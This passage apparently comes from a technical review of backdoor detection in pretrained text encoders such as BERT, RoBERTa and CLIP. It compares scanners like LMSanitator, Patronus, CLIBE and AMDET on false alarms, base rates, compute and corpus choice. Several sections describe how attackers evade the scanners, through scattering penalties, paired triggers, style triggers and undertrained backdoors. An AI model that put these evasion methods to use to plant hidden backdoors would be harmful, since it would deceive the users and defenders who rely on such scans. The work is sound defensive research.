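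A later result supports this. Zhao and colleagues ran Patronus on 15 clean encoders in December 2025 and got no false alarms. But 15 is a small sample, and a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 18% would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all of them.

Wei and colleagues conclude that LMSanitator tends to miss backdoors in large models and to raise false alarms on small ones. The counts support the first claim, with 35 of the 40 misses on the two large encoders, but not the second, since the large encoders had 16 false alarms and the small ones 13.

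Following the advice to run more loops on large models raises the risk of a false alarm, because each loop is another chance to flag a clean encoder. If every loop carried the same independent risk, a 6% false-alarm rate after 30 loops would mean about 0.2% per loop, and a search of 1,000 loops would flag 87% of clean encoders. The true figure is probably lower, since a few unusual models may account for most of the false alarms. Still, a defender shouldn't extend a scan indefinitely and treat the first surviving candidate as proof of a backdoor.

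### How often an alarm is real

Half of the models in the test had a backdoor. In a public repository the share is presumably much smaller, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of backdoored models, the proportion of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The counts give a detection rate of $440/480=91.7\%$ and a false-alarm rate of $29/480=6.0\%$. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a defender scans 100,000 models. LMSanitator would flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored models and about 6,036 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

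| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Nobody knows what share of encoders have backdoors, and it surely differs between those from a well-known laboratory and those uploaded from an anonymous account. The calculation may also make a clean verdict look better than it is. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, only about 1 in 11,000 of those that pass would have one, but that figure is low mostly because backdoors were rare to begin with.

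A scan of real models shows the same problem on a small scale. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) run their detector for backdoors in text classifiers on 49 popular models from Hugging Face. It flagged three. When they tried suspected triggers on those three models, two misclassified almost nothing. The third, a toxic-comment detector with more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of one kind of triggered text. The backdoor detector had a false-alarm rate of about 3% on the clean models in their own tests, so we would expect one or two false alarms among 49 models.

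An LMSanitator alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 15, the ratio of its detection rate (91.7%) to its false-alarm rate (6.0%). If the odds start at 1 to 999, an alarm raises them to about 1 to 66. To reach even odds, a second test would have to be 66 times as likely to confirm a real backdoor as a false alarm. Repeating the search from other starting points won't achieve this, since it may find the same harmless peculiarity again.

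### Finding real tokens that reproduce the vector

A better second test is to look for text with the same effect as the free embeddings. If $c$ is the recovered vector, the defender looks for a trigger $t$ with a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,d\big(f(x\oplus t),\,c\big).$$

For one-token triggers, the single-token sweep can give this value for every token in the vocabulary. A real trigger brings the distance between the outputs and $c$ close to zero, while an ordinary word barely changes it. Two triggers in one sentence can produce a mixed vector, so the defender should also try pairs of the most promising tokens.

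For longer triggers, knowing $c$ makes the search easier, because $c$ can replace the label in DBS and give the search a fixed target again. It also solves much of the calibration problem with rollback, because a trigger that reproduces $c$ has a loss near zero, however far $c$ lies from the clean outputs. This combination seems promising, but no one has published a test of it.

Zhao and colleagues confirm a candidate word without using a recovered vector. They insert it into clean sentences and require two things:

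1. The average cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the word is below 0.4.
2. The average similarity between the outputs for different sentences with the word is above 0.9.

This rule was right 98.7% of the time on a mixture of ordinary words and real triggers. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same mixture, but accuracy stayed above 97% when the first threshold varied between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.85 and 0.95. The same thresholds gave 95.3% accuracy on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

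A confirmed word may not be one the attacker chose. Of the triggers that Patronus flagged in backdoored encoders, the attacker had planted only 52.5%, with 83% in the tests with whole words and 41% in those with short tokens. The unplanted words still force the encoder to produce a fixed output, so they are evidence of a backdoor, but a defender can't tell from a list of confirmed words how many triggers the attacker planted or which ones.

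A failed search for tokens is harder to interpret, because the candidate may be a false alarm or the trigger may be a phrase that the search couldn't reach. Even Patronus missed some whole-word triggers. If a comparable encoder is available from a trusted publisher, replacing the suspect one may take less work than investigating further.

### Monitoring live outputs

Wei and colleagues instead confirm their vectors by waiting for somebody to use the trigger. They keep only the signs of each recovered vector, and a monitor compares these with the signs of the encoder's output for every incoming text. If more than 80% of the signs agree (at least 615 of 768), the monitor treats the text as triggered.

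It then searches for the trigger by leaving out each word in turn, starting with the first, and rerunning the encoder each time. If removing a single word never ends the match, it tries every pair of neighbouring words, then longer stretches up to a set limit. For a 20-word text, this takes at most 20 extra runs for a one-word trigger and 39 for a two-word trigger. The words whose removal ends the match are the suspected trigger, and the classifier receives the text without them.

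This check works only if the encoder's weights haven't changed since the scan, as is the case in prompt-tuning. For clean texts, it added 7% to 20% to the running time on the four encoders tested.

Across 72 combinations of task, attack and encoder, monitoring lowered the attack's success rate below 5% in 50 cases and below 1% in 40. The rate stayed above 15% in five cases. The monitor had a complete list of the planted vectors in these tests, because Wei and colleagues added every one that their search had missed. They argue that an attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found. But they also count an attack as successful if any one of the six triggers works, and an attacker who tried all six would find any trigger whose vector was missing from the list.

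An attacker could also use two triggers at once. If the encoder averages two orthogonal target vectors, the result is close to zero in the half of the coordinates where they differ, so its signs there are roughly random. The output then matches each vector in about $0.5+0.5\times0.5=75\%$ of its signs, too few to set off the monitor. A defender should therefore keep the mixed vectors found in a long search.

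### How often clean text matches by accident

Wei and colleagues calculate that clean text almost never reaches the 80% threshold. They assume that each of the 768 signs matches the target independently with probability 1/2. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exceeding 80% is $1.1\times10^{-66}$.

Wei and colleagues' measurements don't fit this assumption well. Under it, the share of matching signs would have a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{768}=1.8$ percentage points, and more than 99% of clean texts would fall between 45% and 55%. They instead describe clean texts as typically below 70%. A clean text at 70% would be 11 standard deviations above the mean, with a probability below $10^{-28}$. If clean texts come anywhere near 70%, the coordinates must be correlated.

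Such dependence can greatly raise the probability that a clean text exceeds 80%. As an extreme example, suppose the 768 signs form 20 equal groups and the signs in each group match or fail together. Exceeding 80% then takes at least 17 matching groups, which has a probability of 0.13%, or about one clean text in 800.

Wei and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the most common sign at each position and builds the target vector from those signs. They estimate that each sign then matches with a probability of at most 0.75 and, again assuming independence, that the chance of a false match rises to 0.05%. With the 20 groups, false matches would make the monitor delete words from 23% of clean texts.

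False matches would also tend to occur in groups. Clean outputs can be very similar, as in Zhao and colleagues' backdoored BERT, so a vector that happened to match the output for one sentence would probably match the outputs for many others. The attack on CLIP's text encoder is an especially difficult case because its target is the normal output for a real text, so harmless prompts with a similar meaning could match it.

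Experiments support the 80% threshold better than the formula does. Wei and colleagues plotted the match rates in four representative cases and found no clean text above the threshold, while most texts with a working trigger were above 90%. In the same four cases, the defence changed accuracy on clean text by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. For a new encoder, a defender can run the monitor on a few thousand clean sentences and see how close the highest match comes to 80%.

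### Attackers who train against the filters

A clean result from LMSanitator means that 30 loops at one output position produced no candidate that survived the filters. It doesn't rule out backdoors at other outputs or backdoors that the search failed to reach. On RoBERTa-large, the scanner missed 22.5% of the backdoored models in the main test. When models had two planted vectors instead of six, it missed 17% of those with single-word triggers and 7% of those with phrase triggers.

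The attacker can also try to evade the filters. Wei and colleagues tested one penalty that scatters the triggered outputs and another that keeps them close to clean outputs, both on the smaller RoBERTa model with a four-class news task.

| Attack and penalty | Trigger causes a wrong label | Trigger gives the expected label | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, scattering, weight 5 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
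| POR, scattering, weight 6 | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| POR, scattering, weight 7 | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| BToP, scattering, weight 70 | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| BToP, closeness, weight 1,000 | 84% | 61% | 77% |

Evading detection reduces the attacker's control over the label. At weight 6, POR gives the expected label in only 38% of cases, not far above the 25% from random guessing. But an attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong still succeeds 78% of the time and escapes detection in half of the models.

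### Triggers without fixed words

All the searches so far look for something to insert. A trigger can also be a property of the whole text, such as a poetic style or an unusual sentence structure. In that case, the attacker rewrites the text instead of adding a word, and two triggered texts need not share any particular word.

CLIBE is built for such triggers. It searches for a change to the weights instead of the input, making limited changes to one attention layer until the classifier assigns a few sentences from one class to another. It then tests whether the same change affects other sentences from the first class uniformly. In a backdoored classifier it should, because the altered weights activate the backdoor without a trigger. CLIBE measures uniformity by the entropy of a histogram of the scores, so low entropy means the scores agree, unlike in LMSanitator. It flags the classifier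 if the entropy is below a fixed threshold.

Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger, each on 320 backdoored classifiers, half based on BERT and half on RoBERTa. A perplexity trigger is a continuation that a language model writes and the attacker appends to the text. The table gives the average share of backdoored classifiers that each method detected.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
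|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 97% | 68% | 38% |
| Style | 95% | 25% | 13% |
| Syntax | 89% | 20% | 29% |

The comparison favoured the older methods because Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each of them on the test models, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 10%. They say word-level inversion can succeed on these backdoors only with a lucky choice of clean sentences. They estimate a less than 5% chance that randomly chosen sentences allow a success rate of 80%.

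CLIBE can't scan a bare encoder because it needs a source label and a target label. Adapting it looks feasible, since its objective already includes a term that draws the [CLS] outputs of different sentences together, and displacement could replace the label term. Nobody appears to have tried this, so a label-free scan currently gives little assurance that an encoder is free of style or syntax triggers.

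Zhao and colleagues consider style triggers a lesser threat. They found that rewriting texts in a biblical style changed nearly every word, and that the encoder's representations of the rewritten texts had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for clean text. They suggest that a simple input filter could catch such texts. That might protect a running system, but someone deciding whether to download an encoder has no triggered texts to examine.

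### Backdoors trained too little or too much

Even with ordinary word triggers, a detector's test results depend on how the testers trained the backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) used RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. They varied the training for each kind of trigger (a word, a sentence or a syntactic structure).

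| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |

They tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier, which learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard set of 140 TrojAI models, these methods had detected 69% to 81% of the backdoors. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech task, the meta-classifier's detection rate could fall from 100% to zero.

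Conservative and aggressive training defeat inversion for different reasons. After conservative training, gradients still lead to the trigger, but its loss was about 5.0 in the case Yan and colleagues examined, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A scanner that requires a loss near zero would reject the trigger. Aggressive training left a flat area around the trigger with almost no gradient to follow.

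These experiments used classifiers, but the same weaknesses probably exist in label-free scans. The 960-model test couldn't reveal the first weakness, because Wei and colleagues discarded backdoored models whose training loss hadn't fully converged. Suppose an attacker stops training early, so that each coordinate of the triggered output is $+1$ or $-1$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. LMSanitator's entropy filter accepts the trigger only if $s$ is below about 0.2. The 0.9 threshold in Patronus requires $s$ to be below about 0.33, because the average similarity between two triggered outputs is $1/(1+s^2)$.

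At $s=0.4$, the real trigger fails both tests, although the target is still 2.5 standard deviations from zero in every coordinate and most triggered texts would probably still get the same label. LMSanitator therefore passes the encoder as clean unless the search happens to find free embeddings that produce a more uniform output than the trigger does. The sign monitor would easily detect the triggered texts, because about 99% of their signs would match the target's, but it can only check for vectors that passed the filters.

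## Probe sentences, search loops and computing time

The main scanners need very different amounts of text. PICCOLO uses up to 20 labelled sentences per class, or 40 in total for a two-class sentiment model. LMSanitator uses 2,000 unlabelled sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. AMDET uses 4,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of text that people typed into an image generator.

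### How many sentences to collect

A search over free embeddings needs more text than a search over real words because it has more ways to fit a small sample by coincidence. To give $n$ sentences the same 768-number output, an insertion must satisfy $768(n-1)$ equations. LMSanitator's seven free embeddings provide $7\times768$ adjustable numbers, the same as the number of equations when $n=8$. With eight sentences or fewer, a suitable insertion may therefore exist in any encoder. With 2,000 sentences there are about 1.5 million equations, and a coincidental fit is much less likely.

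This count is only a rough guide, because the equations aren't linear and approximate solutions can pass the filters. A large corpus also can't rule out natural backdoor features, such as the embedding that overrides thousands of prompts in the official CLIP. Keeping a few hundred sentences out of the search is still worthwhile, to test whether a recovered insertion works on new text.

*Assimilation Matters* tested AMDET on CLIP with different numbers of prompts. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that half of the encoders were clean.

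| Prompts | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged | Similarity to real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.0% | 36% | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 37% | 0.85 |
| 4,000 | 97.3% | 31% | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 96.7% | 27% | 0.80 |

Two thousand prompts were enough to find nearly all the backdoors, and larger sets mainly reduced false alarms. AMDET uses 4,000 by default because of the results in the last column. The drop in that column at 5,000 has no obvious cause and may be noise.

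The test also lengthened the search, from at most 400 updates with 2,000 prompts to 1,000 updates with 5,000 prompts. False alarms fell even though a longer search has more chances to produce them, so the extra variety probably helped.

### Where the sentences come from

AMDET's second corpus test used 4,000 texts from each of three sources: prompts from DiffusionDB, captions from COCO (a set of everyday photographs), and texts generated by ChatGPT. AMDET found more than 92% of the backdoored encoders with each source. With DiffusionDB, the recovered output had a similarity of 0.89 to the real one, compared with about 0.7 for the other two sources. *Assimilation Matters* attributes the difference to DiffusionDB's longer and more complex texts.

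Synthetic text therefore seems an acceptable substitute for reaching a yes-or-no verdict when nothing better is available. But the comparison covers only recall and similarity, so it doesn't show whether some sources cause more false alarms.

LMSanitator has had no such test. Wei and colleagues took their probe sentences from WikiText, which they also used to plant the POR and BToP backdoors. The two sets of sentences don't overlap, but they are the same kind of text, so the encoders had learned to respond to triggers in the sort of sentence that the scanner later used. These results provide little evidence of how well LMSanitator works when the defender's text differs from the attacker's, for example when someone uses product reviews to scan an encoder poisoned with encyclopedia articles.

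In the LMSanitator tests, only NeuBA had a mismatch between the attack text and the probe sentences, because it was planted with BookCorpus, a collection of books. LMSanitator missed far more NeuBA models than POR or BToP models, but it missed about as many POR-NER models, which were apparently planted with WikiText and so had no mismatch. A mismatch may make detection harder, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

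There is some reason to expect only a modest effect, because triggers planted with Wikipedia text also worked on news articles, restaurant reviews and emails in the same study. A defender can reduce the remaining risk with little effort by mixing text from several sources.

### Sentences that mislead the search

Probe sentences that are too alike leave the concentration term little to measure. A defender can check for this by encoding the corpus without any insertion. The mean squared distance between the outputs for two clean sentences should be several times 0.08, about the maximum that LMSanitator's entropy filter accepts. Adding topics or removing near-duplicates can increase this distance.

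Sentences that are too short cause a similar problem. Seven inserted embeddings make up 58% of the input with a five-token sentence and 12% with a 50-token sentence. When the sentences are short, most of the input is the same every time, so the outputs may converge even without a backdoor. Very long sentences take more computing time and can exceed the encoder's limit, which is 77 tokens for CLIP.

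The corpus may also contain the trigger by chance. Sentences that contain it already produce the target vector, so inserting the trigger again hardly changes their output. If a share $q$ of the sentences contains the trigger, the average displacement falls from $D$ to $(1-q)D$. With a displacement of 1.25 and a required minimum of 0.5, LMSanitator could tolerate the trigger in up to 60% of the sentences. AMDET is much more sensitive, because its rule requires the output to turn away from its clean value for at least 95% of the test prompts. A backdoor would fail this rule if its trigger occurred in more than 5% of them.

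Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who deliberately chooses words that are common in the probe text. They divided words into three groups by frequency in the corpus.

| Encoder | Rare (below 0.01%) | Moderate (0.01–0.1%) | Frequent (above 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% |

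The table gives the share of backdoored models that LMSanitator detected. Using common words as triggers did not help the attacker avoid detection, and on RoBERTa-large, rare words were harder to detect. Wei and colleagues suspect this is because rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, farther from the search's starting points.

The test doesn't cover a corpus in which many sentences contain the trigger. A word that makes up 0.1% of a text occurs in only about 2.5% of 25-word sentences. The frequent words didn't work as triggers on their own, so Wei and colleagues combined them into phrases, which are much rarer than the individual words.

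An accidental trigger can even help the defender, because sentences that contain it have almost the same output although they are about different things. The defender can look for unrelated sentences with nearly identical clean outputs in one pass over the corpus, which may expose the backdoor before any search begins.

### How many loops to run

On a RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, LMSanitator's search converged about once in 20 loops. If each loop has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of $L$ loops succeeds is $1-0.95^L$. For the default of 30 loops this gives

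$$1-0.95^{30}=1-0.215=78.5\%.$$

Wei and colleagues measured 77% for single-word triggers and 80% for phrases, with 30 models in each group. To reach 95%, a defender needs

$$L\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4,$$

so 59 loops. A 99% chance takes 90.

The formula assumes all models are equally hard to search. Suppose the search had a 10% chance of success per loop in half of the models and no chance in the rest. The average would still be 5%, but 30 loops would detect only 48% of the models. The measured rates are far above that, which suggests the models were about equally hard to search. With 30 models per group, though, a rate near 78% has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the close match to the formula is partly luck.

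More planted vectors make detection easier because the scanner only has to find one of them. Each vector adds another region of low loss that a loop can reach. If each vector adds 5% to a loop's chance of success, two vectors give a 10% chance and six give 30%.

| Planted vectors in RoBERTa-large | Predicted detection after 30 loops | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 77% (words), 80% (phrases) |
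| 2 | 95.8% | 83% (words), 93% (phrases) |
| 6 | Above 99.9% | 93% (POR, words and phrases mixed) |

The measured rates rise more slowly than predicted, probably because some vectors are much harder to reach than others and so add less than 5%.

The one-vector case is a problem mainly for this encoder. On RoBERTa-base, LMSanitator detected 97% of the models with one vector and 90–97% of those with two. On both sizes of BERT it detected all of them, although with 30 detections out of 30, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. An attacker who uses a single vector also cannot choose the label.

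Extra loops also bring more false alarms. LMSanitator flagged seven of 60 clean RoBERTa-large models (12%) when scanning [CLS]. If the risk per loop stayed the same, 59 loops would flag about 22% of clean models.

### Running times

Wei and colleagues timed LMSanitator against POR backdoors on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The last two columns show their times divided by the number of loops.

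| Encoder | 30 loops | 1,000 loops | Seconds per loop (30) | Seconds per loop (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 min | 3.4 h | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 min | 3.7 h | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| XLNet-base | 17 min | 9.3 h | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 min | 13.7 h | 32.1 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 16 min | 11.2 h | 31.7 | 40.3 |
| XLNet-large | 44 min | 24.4 h | 87.7 | 87.7 |

At 31.7 seconds per loop, the 59 loops for RoBERTa-large take 31 minutes. Scanning four kinds of output ([CLS], [MASK], the average over all tokens and the individual tokens) would take about two hours. The loops of a detection scan are independent until one finds a candidate, so a defender with several GPUs can run them in parallel.

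The search is slow on XLNet partly because its loops succeed so often. Early stopping halves the computing time of most failed loops, but all 20 loops converged on the XLNet models in the comparison with PICCOLO, so none ended early. This is also consistent with the time per loop being the same in the short and long searches.

The time for a scan is roughly the product of the number of loops, the passes over the corpus per loop, the number of sentences and the time per sentence. Doubling the corpus therefore doubles the time unless the defender halves the number of passes. The defender can, at no loss, store the clean outputs instead of recomputing them with LMSanitator's frozen copy, which removes one of the two forward passes in each update. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, this saves around a third of the computation.

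Tuning can take longer than scanning. At the speeds Wei and colleagues report, poisoning the five practice models used to set LMSanitator's thresholds takes up to about two hours for RoBERTa-base and six hours for RoBERTa-large. The defender can reuse the settings for other encoders of the same architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews the whole competition, also lists computing needs and careful tuning among the main limitations of trigger inversion. Inversion still performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds.

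AMDET took an average of 336 seconds per encoder on an RTX 4090, a newer and faster card, with a range of 221 to 386 seconds across the encoder families and attacks. The time stayed near 300 seconds for triggers of one to 15 tokens, as expected, since the search always optimises a single embedding.

An AMDET scan makes at most 800 updates, so each takes at least 0.4 seconds on average. An LMSanitator update on BERT-base takes at most about 0.11 seconds, although it processes 32 sentences and an AMDET update processes ten. AMDET is probably slower because it evaluates the loss at many points around the embedding and tests the result on separate prompts after every update. Running these checks only every 20 updates should make the scan much faster and reduce false alarms.

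Liu and colleagues report PICCOLO times of 279 seconds for DistilBERT, 350 for BERT and 513 for GPT. Wei and colleagues compare LMSanitator's 7 minutes and 3 seconds on BERT-base with 5 minutes and 50 seconds for PICCOLO. The PICCOLO time is exactly the 350 seconds that Liu and colleagues report, so Wei and colleagues probably took it from the PICCOLO paper instead of measuring it on their own machine. Their comparison also leaves out the time to train a proxy classifier, which PICCOLO needs before it can scan a bare encoder.

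### How the number of classes affects the cost

PICCOLO takes 350 seconds to scan a sentiment model with two classes, or 175 seconds per suspected label. At that rate, a scanner that tries each label in turn takes $175K$ seconds for $K$ classes. Some backdoors in ordinary classifiers affect only sentences from one particular class. To find these, the scanner has to try every ordered pair of labels, which takes $175K(K-1)$ seconds.

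| Classes | One search per label | One search per pair of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 min | 6 min |
| 4 | 12 min | 35 min |
| 9 | 26 min | 3.5 h |
| 100 | 4.9 h | 20 days |

These estimates are approximate because they assume that each search uses the same number of sentences of the same length. In PICCOLO's tests on named entity recognition, for example, scanning a BERT model took only 343 seconds, even though those models have more labels than the sentiment models. Shorter texts may partly explain the faster scan.

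For a task-agnostic backdoor, one search per label is enough because the trigger affects every sentence. But a defender with a proxy classifier still has to collect 20 labelled examples for each class, and each class added to catch more target vectors requires another search. The running time of a label-free scan grows with the number of output positions and doesn't depend on which classifier the user builds later.

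### Which models researchers have tested

LMSanitator's twelve encoders range from 45 megabytes to 1.6 gigabytes on disk. The largest, DeBERTa-large, has about 400 million parameters, assuming four bytes each. File size is a poor guide to scanning time. ALBERT-large is only 68 megabytes because it reuses the same weights in every layer, but scanning it takes as long as scanning BERT-large, which is about 19 times the size.

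Tests on larger models are less complete. Zhao and colleagues tested their rule for confirming trigger words on GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested their search on models as large as Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, but it relies on class labels.

In the closest recent test on models built for search, published in September 2026, Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in two retrievers, E5 and Contriever. Retrievers are encoders that match questions with documents. The answer-quality scores listed with the detection results for the main attack match E5's, so they apparently tested detection of that attack only on E5.

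Their inversion optimised one free embedding for 120 steps on 128 unlabelled questions, with a clean retriever as the reference model. Each step used 32 questions, for a total of 3,840 question passes, about as many as an LMSanitator loop makes if it ends after going through its corpus twice. The trigger was the ordinary word "author", which occurred in 3% of the question pool, so a sample of 128 contained about four triggered questions.

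Xu and colleagues then scored other questions by how closely any of their tokens matched the recovered embedding. A useless score would rank a triggered question above a clean one 50% of the time. The actual rate differed from 50% by an average of 40 points for a backdoor that suppresses relevant documents, and by 27 points for one that always retrieves the same document, which is closer to a fixed target vector. The inversion therefore picked up information about the trigger. But the test only compared questions within a backdoored retriever and did not classify whole models, so it doesn't measure how often clean retrievers would be falsely flagged.

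No published label-free scan appears to cover embedding models with several billion parameters. RoBERTa-large has about 350 million parameters, so if time grows in proportion to size, a loop on a 4-billion-parameter encoder would take about six minutes on the same card, and 30 loops would take about three hours. The convergence rate is harder to predict. If only one loop in 100 succeeded, reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 299 loops, or about 30 hours, for a single output position.
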